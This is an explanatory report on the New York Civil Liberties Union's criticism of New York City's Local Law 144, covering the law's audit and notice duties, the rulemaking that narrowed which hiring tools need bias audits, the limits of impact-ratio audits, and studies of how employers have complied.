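# The New York Civil Liberties Union's criticism of New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring algorithms

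## What does Local Law 144 require, and why did the NYCLU oppose the original bill?

Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers and employment agencies in New York City from using software to help decide whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software before using it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

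The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), the New York affiliate of the American Civil Liberties Union, has criticised the law since it was a bill. Daniel Schwarz, who is the NYCLU's Senior Privacy and Technology Strategist (*Common Questions About Automatic License Plate Readers*), testified on the bill for the organisation. He wanted more regulation of hiring algorithms than the bill offered, and feared that a weak law could help harmful tools spread.

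### The law's duties, penalties and dates

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) as a computational process, built on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or artificial intelligence, that issues a "simplified output" used "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". A simplified output is a score, classification, ranking or recommendation. A program that scores résumés is an AEDT if the score alone determines who gets an interview, but a spreadsheet or a junk-mail filter is not. The word "substantially" is open to interpretation, and DCWP later interpreted it narrowly in its rules.

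An employer's main duty is to have a bias audit, which the law defines as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor", no more than a year before using the tool. The auditor must at least test for disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The audit must cover the groups listed on a federal workforce form, which sorts people by sex and by race or ethnicity. Under DCWP's final rules, the auditor compares the rate at which the tool selects or favourably scores each group with the rate for the most successful group.

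Neither the law nor the rules set a pass mark for the audit. An employer whose audit finds a wide gap between groups can publish the figures and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though it may still be breaking other discrimination law.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, along with the date it began using the tool. At least ten business days before use, it must also tell candidates and employees who live in the city that it will use an AEDT and which job qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must let a candidate request another selection process or an accommodation, but under DCWP's rules the employer need not provide another process. Anyone who asks in writing can learn what type of data the tool collects, where the data come from and how long the employer keeps them, unless the employer's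 website already gives this information or disclosure would break another law.

A first violation costs up to $500, and each later one between $500 and $1,500. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so using an unaudited tool for thirty days could cost at most $44,000. Each failure to notify a candidate is also a separate violation, which could mean larger penalties for an employer with thousands of applicants. The city's lawyers can also ask a court to order compliance. DCWP's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists a missing audit, a missing summary and missing notices as grounds for complaint, but not a biased result.

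DCWP is stronger now than when it became responsible for the law. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's client alert, the agency has gained money, staff and a research division this year under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. Levine came from the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions an early focus, according to the alert. The firm advises companies to inventory their AEDTs.

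The law took more than three years to get from introduction to enforcement. The bill, Int. 1894-2020, was introduced on 27 February 2020 (Bloomberg Law, *NYC Council Bill Would Regulate Use of Algorithms in Hiring*, 2020). The Council passed an amended version by 38 votes to 4 on 10 November 2021 (Gurrieri, *NYC AI Bias Bill May Be Compliance Headache For Employers*, 2021). The mayor returned it unsigned that December, but it still became law, effective 1 January 2023.

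DCWP published draft rules on 23 September 2022 and, after a hearing, a second draft on 23 December. It first postponed enforcement to 15 April 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *NYC Updates Proposed Rules & Announces Public Hearing* (2023). DCWP issued the final rules on 6 April and postponed enforcement again, to 5 July, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Law* (2023). Schwarz was still objecting for the NYCLU in January 2023, and his comment is one of the 19 on DCWP's page for the second draft, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

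### The NYCLU's case against the 2020 bill

The bill that Schwarz addressed in November 2020 differed a good deal from the law. Crowell & Moring's *NYC Considers Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Hiring* (2020) sets out the bill's terms. It placed the main duties on companies selling hiring tools. A seller had to show that its tool had been audited for bias in the past year, and had to offer the buyer a further audit every year at no extra cost. The bill called the audit "an impartial evaluation" but did not say who should carry it out. Employers only had to tell candidates, within 30 days of using a tool, that they had used it and which qualifications or characteristics it had assessed.

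Schwarz (2020), in *Testimony of Daniel Schwarz*, told the Council's technology committee on 13 November that the bill "laudably attempts to tackle bias" in hiring. The NYCLU still opposed it "in its current form" because it "would give cover to vendors to continue to sell discriminatory systems". The objection is that vendors have a financial interest in a clean audit. If the law lets them test their own products, or hire a friendly firm to do it, most will report no bias, and they can then show customers a certificate that the city required. Employers may buy more of the tools as a result.

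Schwarz also objected to what the bill left out. Because it regulated sales, employers could use a hiring algorithm without any audit if they already had it or built it themselves. He gave the example of Amazon, which had built a recruiting tool that turned out to be biased against women. The bill's definition covered only systems based on statistical theory that filter for a "preferred candidate", and Schwarz wanted it to cover other kinds of assessment, as well as tools that rate or reject people.

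Schwarz thought the notice was nearly useless. An applicant who learned which characteristics a tool had assessed would still be unlikely to find out whether it had discriminated, and even that list might be hard to obtain if the tool used machine learning. The bill also gave applicants no right to sue. Schwarz expected little enforcement without that right, because the city's Commission on Human Rights had too little capacity. He asked for attorneys' fees for applicants who won and protection from retaliation for those who complained.

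Most of his evidence that algorithms do harm came from outside hiring. For example, a Medicaid system in Arkansas misjudged the care needs of people with cerebral palsy or diabetes, and the error surfaced only after long litigation forced the disclosure of the system's code. Such examples support his demand for outside scrutiny because they show how long a fault can stay hidden. They don't show how often hiring tools discriminate, which hardly anyone outside the vendors could know in 2020.

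Two days earlier, the NYCLU and 11 other groups, including the Legal Aid Society and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, had signed a letter to the bill's sponsor, Laurie Cumbo. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, published the letter as *Int. 1894-2020* (2020). The signatories made many of the same points and refused to support the bill as drafted. They feared it would be "little more than a dead letter" without a private right of action, which would let affected people sue under the law themselves.

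The letter also went further than Schwarz's testimony. The groups argued that an audit before sale could not establish disparate impact, because the law measures impact against the applicants for a particular job, and only the employer has those data. They wanted auditors to consider less discriminatory alternatives and to test accessibility. They pointed out that the bill set no penalty for selling or using a tool that failed its audit, and proposed that the Commission on Human Rights receive all results and keep a "banned list". They also asked that the city's own hiring meet the same standard.

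### Industry and academic witnesses

Business opponents objected to the bill for different reasons. The Consumer Data Industry Association (2020), which represents credit bureaus and background-check companies, told the committee that hiring algorithms often reduce bias because they apply the same criteria to everyone, and that the bill did nothing about the unconscious bias of human recruiters. It added that federal and city law already protected applicants, and that employers needed fast remote hiring during the pandemic. It is fair to demand that algorithms be compared with human recruiters, but the association supported its position with laws and agency guidance and cited no study in which a tool had done better than people.

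The NYCLU's privacy argument was stronger. The 2020 bill called for audits covering every category in the city's discrimination law, including disability, sexual orientation, caregiver status and reproductive health decisions. To run them, a company would have to collect that information from applicants.

The academics who testified were mostly in favour. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, spoke "in strong support of the bill". But she also warned, in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich before New York City Council Committee on Technology* (Stoyanovich, 2020), that much work remained if the audits were to be "more than a rubber stamp". She wanted auditors to follow uniform public criteria, look beyond disparate impact, and check whether a tool picks out promising candidates any better than a coin flip. She also thought applicants should get a short standard label,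 like a nutrition label, so they could understand and contest the information the tool had used.

Manish Raghavan, then a researcher at Cornell University, called the bill "a step in the right direction" and described a weakness in the four-fifths rule, the test vendors tended to use. Under this federal rule of thumb, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. In *Testimony of Manish Raghavan before New York City Council Committee on Technology*, Raghavan (2020) described a tool that recommends Black and white candidates at equal rates but is good at spotting the strongest white candidates and poor at spotting the strongest Black ones. The tool satisfies the rule, but the best Black candidates are more likely to lose out. Raghavan asked the Council to make auditors report this "differential validity". He also cautioned that auditors cannot test for bias on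 traits for which vendors hold no data, such as sexual orientation, and that an audit "cannot certify that a tool is free of bias".

That last warning is close to Schwarz's point about cover. The supporters and the NYCLU largely agreed about what was wrong with the audits but disagreed about whether to back an imperfect bill. Neither side had much evidence. Schwarz named no audit law that had led to wider use of bad tools, and the two academics named none that had curbed them. Two New York vendors, HiredScore and Pymetrics, supported the bill at the hearing, which fits Schwarz's suspicion, though vendors who were confident in their products would probably have done the same.

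Some opponents later gave up on audits. In April 2021, 13 groups called for a complete moratorium on AEDTs instead, in the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Letter to Council Member Cumbo on Amending Intro 1894-2020*. Four of them had signed the November letter. The NYCLU had also signed the November letter but did not sign the April one, so the call for a general moratorium cannot be attributed to it. Schwarz took a narrower position in 2020, telling the Council that technologies with a significant discriminatory impact "require outright bans or moratoria", above all in high-stakes areas.

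### What the Council changed

The Council rewrote much of the bill before voting on it in November 2021. The table lists the objections of the NYCLU and its allies alongside the original and revised texts.

| Objection in 2020 | Bill of 2020 | Law as enacted | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sales count, so existing and in-house tools escape | Audit duty on sellers | Audit duty on employers and agencies that use a tool | Yes |
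| Vendors can audit themselves | "Impartial evaluation", auditor unspecified | Independent auditor | Mostly |
| The public sees no results | Results go to the buyer | Summary on the employer's website | Mostly |
| Definition of the tools is narrow | Automatic filters for preferred candidates | Any score, classification or recommendation that substantially assists or replaces discretion | Partly |
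| Too few employment decisions count | Hiring, pay and other terms of employment | Hiring and promotion | No; narrower than the bill |
| Notice is thin | Within 30 days after use | Ten business days before use, with data details on request | Partly |
| Applicants cannot sue under the law | No right to sue | No right to sue; existing rights stay | No |
| No attorneys' fees or protection from retaliation | Neither | Neither | No |
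| No penalty for using a biased tool | None | None | No |

The largest change was to regulate the use of hiring tools instead of their sale, which fully answered Schwarz's first objection. An employer now needs an audit even if its tool is old or built in-house. Vendors no longer have duties, so a company may sell an unaudited tool in New York, but the buyer breaks the law by using it.

The Council accepted the NYCLU's principle that auditors should be independent, and DCWP defined independence in its final rules. An auditor may not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and during the audit may not work for the vendor or employer or hold a financial interest in either. These rules prohibit in-house audits, but the "friendly third parties" that Schwarz worried about are harder to exclude because the vendor or employer can still pick the auditor. He had asked for an independent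 process designed by experts and stakeholders, which the law does not provide.

Others besides the NYCLU asked for these changes. *Public Engagement Showreel*, a December 2020 summary from NYU's Center for Responsible AI, which Stoyanovich co-directs, lists improvements that supportive experts had sought at the hearing. Among them are independent yearly audits, open to the public and binding on employers' use of the tools. The enacted text therefore shows that the objections were reasonable, but it is much weaker evidence of whose testimony persuaded the Council.

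The law is weaker in two respects than the bill the NYCLU opposed. It leaves out pay and other terms of employment, which the bill had included in its definition of an employment decision. The bill also required audits to cover every category in the city's discrimination law, while the final law requires them to cover only sex and race or ethnicity, so auditors need not check for bias by age or disability. The narrower audit resolves the industry's privacy complaint and some of Raghavan's practical doubts, but it leaves out several groups that Schwarz had named, including people with disabilities.

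The law improved the timing of notice more than its content. Candidates now hear about the tool beforehand, when they can still ask for an accommodation. But they still receive a list of qualifications and characteristics, which Schwarz had thought too little to reveal discrimination.

The NYCLU and its allies had tied enforcement to a private right of action, which the Council did not adopt. The Council did add a clause saying that the law does not limit anyone's right to bring a civil action or the powers of the Commission on Human Rights. This grants the coalition's request that compliance never shield an employer from other discrimination claims, but it only preserves rights that applicants already had.

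The coalition was also concerned about hiring by city agencies, which the city did not address until later. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), passed in December 2025, requires the city's technology department to study how AEDTs affect municipal employees, including how they are hired, and report to the mayor and the Council. The law sets no deadline for finishing the study.

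## Which hiring tools escape the law?

The Council never defined "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", the phrase that determines which tools need an audit. In ordinary English, a tool can assist substantially without deciding anything. The law's exemption for harmless software fits this reading, because it covers only tools that do not even "support" discretionary decisions and do not "materially impact" anyone.

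DCWP chose a stricter reading. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool meets the definition only if the employer does one of three things with its simplified output:

- relies on it alone and considers nothing else (sole reliance);
- gives it more weight than any other criterion (greatest weight);
- uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment (overruling).

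Whether a tool needs an audit therefore depends on how the employer uses it as well as on the software. Two companies can buy the same product and only one have to get it audited, because that company gives the product's score more weight than any other factor. In July 2026, the city's website still listed this version as DCWP's adopted rule.

### The equal-weights example

The greatest-weight test was already in the first draft, DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022). That October, Schwarz objected on behalf of the NYCLU that the test "goes beyond the law's intent and meaning". He meant that DCWP had added a condition the Council had not, so that a tool that helps substantially would escape the law unless it also mattered more than any other factor. He repeated the objection in January 2023 because the second draft had kept the test.

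In what he called "the most absurd case", an employer gives two tools equal weight and neither falls under the law. Suppose each tool counts for 40% of an applicant's total and an interview counts for 20%. Neither tool outweighs every other criterion, because the two tie. The employer does not rely solely on either, and adding up the scores does not overrule anyone's decision. So neither tool needs an audit, although the tools together account for 80% of the total. An applicant who gets 80 out of 100 from both tools and 20 from the interviewer scores 68 points, while one who gets 30 from both tools and 100 from the interviewer scores 44. If the employer changed the tools' weights to 41% and 39%, the first would need an audit and the second still would not.

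If the employer drops the interview and gives each tool 50% of the weight, no person takes part in the decision. Even so, the sole-reliance test, read literally, does not cover either tool. It applies to an employer that relies on "a simplified output" with "no other factors considered", and each tool's score is another factor beside the other's. Neither tool outweighs the other, and there is no separate conclusion for them to overrule. The wording therefore gives the employer an argument that the law does not apply. DCWP or a court would have good reason to reject this reading and treat the two scores as one output, because the law expressly covers tools that "replace" discretion and here there is no discretion left.

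The loophole has limits. If software merges the two scores into a single number, that number is itself a simplified output, and it carries 80% of the weight in the first example and all of it in the second. If a tool rejects applicants before anyone looks at them, the employer has relied on that tool alone for those rejections. DCWP added to an example in the final rules that a résumé-screening tool needs an audit even if the employer uses it "only to screen at an early point in the application process". A tool is most likely to escape the law when a recruiter weighs its score together with other information.

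Schwarz thought this ordinary case was a bigger problem than the absurd one, because a tool can fall short of the threshold and still have a significant effect on applicants. Data & Society, a non-profit research institute, raised the same problem in a submission on the second draft, included in DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023). It asked whether a score with 49% of the weight would escape the law, while one with 20% would need an audit if eight other factors had 10% each. Under the wording of the rules, the answer to both is yes, provided that in the first case a single other criterion has the remaining 51%.

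| How the employer decides | Software's share of the decision | Audit needed? |
|---|---|---|
| One tool and nothing else | 100% | Yes, sole reliance |
| A tool rejects applicants before a person sees them | 100% of those rejections | Yes, sole reliance |
| One tool at 20%, eight other factors at 10% each | 20% | Yes, greatest weight |
| One tool at 49%, an interview at 51% | 49% | No |
| Two tools at 40% each, an interview at 20% | 80% | No, for either tool |
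| Two tools at 50% each | 100% | No if read literally, but open to challenge |

Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, told DCWP that very few organisations measure how much a tool's output contributes to a decision compared with other factors. Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, predicted that employers would describe every decision as holistic, with no factor counting most. That description would be hard to disprove if an employer had never written down any weights.

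DCWP narrowed the overruling test during the rulemaking. The first draft also covered employers that used a score to "modify" a conclusion, but DCWP deleted that wording in December with a second *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022). Suppose a recruiter ranks an applicant third, sees a poor score and moves the applicant down to eighth. The recruiter has used the score to modify a conclusion, but it is debatable whether the recruiter has used it to overrule one.

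The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a non-profit that works on civil rights and technology, had already objected that DCWP's reading in the first draft was "narrower than the statutory definition" (CDT, 2022). In January it added that the deletion could let employers escape the law by calling a tool's outputs "recommendations", which managers would then approve without scrutiny. Schwarz's January comment does not mention the deletion, so this criticism came from the NYCLU's allies.

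### Software outside the definition altogether

DCWP's definition of "simplified output" excluded the results of tools that "translate or transcribe existing text", such as those that convert a résumé from a PDF or transcribe a recorded interview. Schwarz also objected that transcription tools "are known to have racial bias" and that another hiring tool could use their transcripts as input. If the software transcribes an applicant's answer incorrectly, a second program may give the applicant a lower score.

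He cited *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam, Lake and colleagues, 2020), which tested systems from five large technology companies. The systems made about 35 errors per hundred words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. These figures explain the NYCLU's concern in 2022, but the systems are now old, so the figures don't show how well current software performs.

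This objection is weaker than the one about weights. A transcript is not a score, ranking or recommendation, so it was probably outside the law even before DCWP excluded it. If an employer feeds transcripts into a scoring tool that must be audited, the auditor compares the final scores by race. That comparison should reflect any harm from bad transcription, though the audit may not identify the cause. But the law requires no audit when a recruiter reads the faulty transcript, or when the scoring tool falls outside the law under the greatest-weight test.

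File conversion can also affect a tool's results. Stoyanovich told DCWP (2023) at its January hearing that Crystal, a personality-testing tool, often produced different profiles from the PDF and plain-text versions of the same résumé. Her finding is about reliability and does not show racial bias, but it suggests that these preparatory steps are less neutral than the exclusion implies.

Both of DCWP's drafts also limited the law to tools that make predictions or classifications and in which a computer chooses at least some of the inputs and their importance. The developer also had to refine the model through cross-validation or with training and testing data. Cross-validation means repeatedly testing a model on data held back from its training. Nathan Mondragon of HireVue, a video-interviewing company, told DCWP that this step is optional, so vendors who skipped it would avoid the law.

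In the final rules, DCWP dropped the requirement to refine the model, saying it wanted to broaden the definition. It kept the three tests and the transcription exclusion unchanged from the second draft.

A formula that people write by hand probably still escapes the law, because no computer chose its inputs or weights. Credo AI gave the example of a system that scores applicants by counting keyword matches between a résumé and a job description. BABL AI, a company that audits algorithms, warned that such simple programs can also make discrimination worse. The NYCLU did not address this point in either of its comments on the rules.

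The law also doesn't cover tools used before anyone applies. DCWP defined a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position. CDT objected that this leaves out software that determines who sees a job advertisement or whom a recruiter approaches. Audits won't count the people these tools pass over, because those people never become candidates.

### The argument over scope

DCWP barely explained its reading. In its second draft, it said it deleted "or modify" to ensure that the definition "is focused", and in the final notice it said the change ensured "greater focus". It did not explain in either notice why a tool should have to outweigh every other criterion, or respond to the equal-weights example.

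Businesses argued more fully for a narrow law. ADP, which provides payroll and hiring software to more than a million employers, praised the first draft for applying the law where a tool was "the primary factor" in a decision, which it said would exempt "supplemental uses" of machine learning. BSA, a trade group for software companies, welcomed the deletion of "or modify" because the change focused the law on cases where software overrides human decisions.

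The US Chamber of Commerce went much further, asking DCWP to remove the greatest-weight and overruling tests, which would have left only sole reliance, and to exempt automated résumé searches. It argued that employers needed these tools to consider more applicants during a labour shortage, and that the tools helped them avoid their own unconscious bias. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, suggested exempting health care. It told DCWP that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted positions in a year, or about 29 for each. Its main worry, though, was the delay caused by the notice period.

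The employers' best argument is that "substantially" is vague, that a company that guesses wrong faces daily penalties, and that an annual audit of every minor score on a recruiter's screen would cost money for little benefit. But the greatest-weight test does not provide much certainty if few employers know how much weight they give each factor. TruEra, which makes software for testing AI models, suggested instead that DCWP publish a list of uses that need an audit. CDT proposed covering any tool whose output is "an important or significant factor" in the decision, which still requires judgment but stays closer to the law's wording.

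If an employer receives too many applications to process without software, that is a good reason to let it use the software. It is an equally good reason to check what the software does, because it affects so many people.

Many others shared the NYCLU's criticism. Seven of the ten speakers at the hearing told DCWP that its definitions were too narrow, including the Freelancers Union and ForHumanity, a charity that develops standards for auditing AI. Selvena Brooks-Powers, a Council member who had voted for the law, said that human judgment "always has some role to play" in hiring, so a strict reading would give employers a loophole. Her statement is evidence of what at least one legislator intended, though she made it more than a year after the vote. In written comments, Sanford Heisler Sharp referred DCWP to the NYCLU's earlier comments, and a coalition that included the Black Institute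 accused business groups of seeking a definition that would exempt almost all common hiring tools.

Some of these critics had a financial interest. BABL AI sells audits, and Pymetrics, a vendor that also spoke against the definition, had marketed its tools as fairer and stood to gain if its competitors had to publish their results. Some also overstated their case. Andrew Hamilton, a former president of the National Black MBA Association's New York chapter, told DCWP that the draft required audits only where an employer left hiring entirely to computers. That describes sole reliance and ignores the greatest-weight test. Even so, the critics included workers' advocates, academics and companies in the industry, and they described the same gap Schwarz had found.

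According to a National Law Review summary published after the final rules came out, a tool was probably covered only if its output was "the most significant or only factor" in a decision. Employers who read it could reasonably conclude that many of their tools needed no audit.

### What employers did with the definition

The best-known count, *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), dates from the law's first year of enforcement. In it, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers (just under 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

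An employer with no published audit may use no hiring software, may have decided that its software falls outside DCWP's tests, or may be violating the law. Outsiders cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance": because employers judge for themselves whether the law applies to them, the absence of an audit is not evidence of a violation.

The rules do not expressly require an employer to publish or file its reasons for deciding that a tool is exempt, so a researcher or an applicant has no document to check. In January 2023, BSA asked DCWP whether a company must produce records to show that a tool is out of scope when users can override its score. BSA said it read the draft rules as requiring none, and the final rules did not add such a requirement to the definition.

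Wright and colleagues also found that nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. They suggest that employers' discretion may explain this too. A company with a poor result has a reason to decide that its tool is not an AEDT, so the public would see mainly the good results. The tools may also have performed well, and the count is consistent with either explanation.

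Interviews give some idea of how employers used their discretion. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the audits. They concluded that the definition had become so narrow that most companies considered their tools exempt. This is close to what the NYCLU had predicted, and it comes from people who had seen the law in operation, but 16 interviews cannot establish what share of employers took that view. The two studies are also not fully independent of the earlier debate, because Jacob Metcalf, a co-author of both, signed Data & Society's comment against the definition.

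Groves and colleagues blame industry lobbying for the narrow definition. The public record supports this only in part. DCWP's first draft already included the greatest-weight test, before any public comments on the draft came in. DCWP then removed "or modify", a change BSA liked. But it also widened its definition of machine learning and refused the Chamber's request to keep only the sole-reliance test. Companies may have lobbied in private before September 2022.

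Both studies are more than two years old and predate the State Comptroller's audit of DCWP's enforcement, so the share of employers that publish audits may have changed. That share remains hard to interpret because employers still decide for themselves whether DCWP's three tests apply to them.

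## What can a bias audit miss?

If the law covers a tool, an auditor must compare how the tool treats different groups. DCWP's final rules set out the calculations, and the NYCLU objects that an audit need not include anything more.

### What auditors calculate

For a tool that selects or classifies applicants, the auditor works out each group's selection rate. For a tool that scores them, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and works out each group's scoring rate. Either rate then gives an impact ratio:

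- Selection rate = people in the group whom the tool moves forward or places in a given class ÷ everyone in the group who applied
- Scoring rate = people in the group who score above the sample's median ÷ everyone in the group with a score
- Impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the rate of the group with the highest rate

If 40 of 100 Hispanic women get an interview, their selection rate is 40%. If the highest rate for any group is 50%, the impact ratio for Hispanic women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.80. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women, for a total of 23 when every group is present.

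The law sets no passing score, although DCWP said its calculations were consistent with the federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. DCWP confirmed in its answers to frequently asked questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that the law requires no action after a poor result. One of DCWP's examples of how to report an audit is for a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In it, 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33, and DCWP does not comment on the result.

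### The NYCLU's case for a broader audit

The New York City Council wrote that a bias audit "shall include but not be limited to" a test for disparate impact. Schwarz argued in January 2023 that the test is therefore only one component of an audit, and DCWP had specified no other. He asked for five further assessments:

- the risks of discrimination an employer should foresee, including those that come from how it sets up and uses the tool;
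- the sources of the training data, and whether the data represent the people likely to apply for the job;
- whether the tool relies on a protected attribute, such as race, or on a proxy for one;
- which less discriminatory inputs the developer considered, and which it adopted;
- whether the tool measures traits the job really needs, and does so by a scientifically valid method.

An auditor cannot answer these questions from impact ratios, which compare only outcomes. A tool that picks applicants at random will get a ratio close to 1.00 for every large group, although it is useless to the employer and unfair to the best candidates. An audit can also miss proxies. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) give the example of spoken language, which can stand in for race even if the model never uses race. Both work for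 Eticas.ai, which sells software for Local Law 144 audits and a more thorough product, so they have a commercial interest in broader audits.

DCWP answers that it set only a minimum. Its rules require the calculations "at a minimum", and its slides for auditors, *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), use the heading "Minimum Calculations". An auditor can add all five of Schwarz's assessments. His reading of the law is still somewhat persuasive, because if the disparate impact test is enough, the words "not be limited to" require nothing. But lawyers often use that phrase just to leave a list open, and the Council named no other component. DCWP could probably have required more, but the wording does not clearly oblige it to.

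In practice, auditors have mostly done little more than the law requires. The best evidence is *Auditing the Audits* (2025), for which Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched employers' careers pages, auditors' websites and search engines for audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, counting the results for each tool and job as one audit, and compiled the figures into a dataset, checking every entry against the original report. Nearly all the audits reported results only for the groups the law requires.

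The study is not independent of the NYCLU's campaign. Two of its six authors, Marissa Gerchick and Ana Gutiérrez, work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The NYCLU is an ACLU affiliate, and the authors thank Schwarz for his advice. Gerchick had already called the audits "incomplete evaluations of bias and discrimination" in a commentary she wrote with Akselrod for the ACLU. But the authors have published their data and code, so anyone can check the figures. They say they probably missed some audits.

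Schwarz also objected that the audits DCWP described did not cover age or disability. A tool that rejects almost everyone over 50 can have perfect ratios for sex and race. The Council is more to blame than DCWP, since it had dropped those categories from the bill. Auditors could test for age with the same formula if applicants gave their ages. Disability is harder to test for, because many applicants don't disclose one and disabilities differ so much that a single ratio would mean little. Schwarz sensibly proposed, following guidance from the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, that the published summary state whether any disability might affect a person's result. This would require knowledge of the tool but not of anyone's medical history. DCWP did not adopt the proposal.

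The arguments for a short, uniform test are mostly practical. An auditor needs only the tool's results and each applicant's sex and race. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who want audits to cover much more, accept that the impact ratio is convenient because it works without knowing which applicants would have done the job well. BNH.AI, which carried out some of the first audits, called specifying an audit "herculean" in a 2023 article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It added that the law already goes further than federal practice by covering combinations of sex and race. A commenter on DCWP's second draft, who gave only the name Tim, argued that a recruiter who glances at a CV for ten seconds leaves no record to audit.

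These are good reasons to start with impact ratios, but weaker reasons to limit an audit to them. Proving that a tool predicts job performance can require a long study, but a vendor should already know where its training data came from and which inputs it considered.

### Small groups and unknown applicants

Schwarz warned that ratios for very small groups would be unrepresentative, and DCWP's "culture fit" example illustrates the problem. Its 168 applicants include four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, three of whom score above the median, which gives the group an impact ratio of 1.00. If one of those three had scored below the median, the ratio would have been 0.67.

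DCWP partly addressed this objection in the final rules. An auditor may now leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. But a ratio's stability depends on the number of people in the group, not on their share of the total. The four men are 2.4% of the applicants in the example, so the auditor would have to report their ratio. In an audit of 10 million applications, an auditor could leave out a group of 190,000, although its ratio would be very stable.

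Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the 2% rule abolished because it "systematically excludes" Native American, Pacific Islander and other small groups. Gerchick and colleagues confirm that ratios for Native Hawaiian and American Indian applicants were frequently missing. But "excludes" is too strong, because auditors don't have to use the exemption. If they do, the summary must still give the group's size and its selection or scoring rate, so readers can work out the ratio themselves.

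Audits have a larger gap when the employer does not know applicants' race or sex. In *Biased Algorithms are Deciding Who Gets Hired*, a commentary for the NYCLU, McCormack and Schwarz described an audit based on 10 million job applications. It left out almost 40 million more because the applicants' race was unknown, so the results by race covered only about a fifth of the total. The undated commentary probably appeared around the end of 2023, because Gerchick and colleagues list it under that year and it links to the NYCLU's collection of audits, which they date to late 2023.

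In the final rules, DCWP added a requirement that auditors state how many people they left out because their race or sex was unknown. Readers can therefore see gaps like this one, but auditors don't have to address them. DCWP also barred auditors from using software to infer applicants' race or sex, which avoids wrong guesses but leaves the data missing.

The missing applicants can skew an audit because they may differ from the rest. BNH.AI explained that applicants usually choose whether to disclose their race and sex, and that employers tend to have better records for people who reached an interview. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.67. If everyone selected states their sex but only one in ten of those rejected does, the auditor sees 60 of 64 men and 40 of 46 women selected, a ratio of 0.93.

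In the study by Gerchick and colleagues, 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, the applicants with missing data far outnumbered those included. To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the lowest and highest selection rates each group could have had, by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to that group and that the tool had either rejected all of them or selected all of them. If the tool selected *s* of *n* known members and there are *x* unknown applicants, the group's true rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

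If a tool selects 45 of 100 women and half of all men, the women's impact ratio is 0.90. If the sex of another 20 applicants is unknown, the women's selection rate could range from 37.5% to 54.2%, and their impact ratio from 0.75 to 1.08.

On this assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers concede that the unknown applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they divided these applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%. Both percentages measure how uncertain the audits are, not how many tools fall short of the four-fifths rule. Auditors could reduce the uncertainty by reporting how often the tool selected the unknown applicants, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. DCWP requires auditors to report only how many unknown applicants there were.

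### Pooled and artificial data

Auditors may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. McCormack and Schwarz objected that a pooled audit can hide the results at any one employer. Suppose ten employers each assess 100 men and 100 women. Nine of them select 50 of each, while the tenth selects 50 men and 25 women. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.50 at the tenth employer but 0.95 in the pooled data, and all ten can publish the pooled figure.

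DCWP's one limit on this is that an employer that has already used the tool can rely on a pooled audit only if it has given the auditor its own data. But as BNH.AI pointed out, DCWP set no minimum for how much of the pool those data must make up. The employers also don't have to be hiring for the same kind of job, so results for nurses can be mixed with results for insurance claims processors.

Pooling helps small employers, which may have too few applicants for a meaningful audit of their own. The rules also let a company with three years of its own data use a pooled audit, which is harder to justify. If DCWP required such companies to publish their own ratios beside the pooled ones, readers could see how the tool performs both in general and at each company.

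Schwarz had asked that audits state where the data came from and why they were relevant to the employer's use of the tool. The final rules require the source and an explanation of the data, but not the reason the data are relevant. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data in a pooled audit came from the employer that posted the audit. In 62% of the audits, they struggled even to identify the job.

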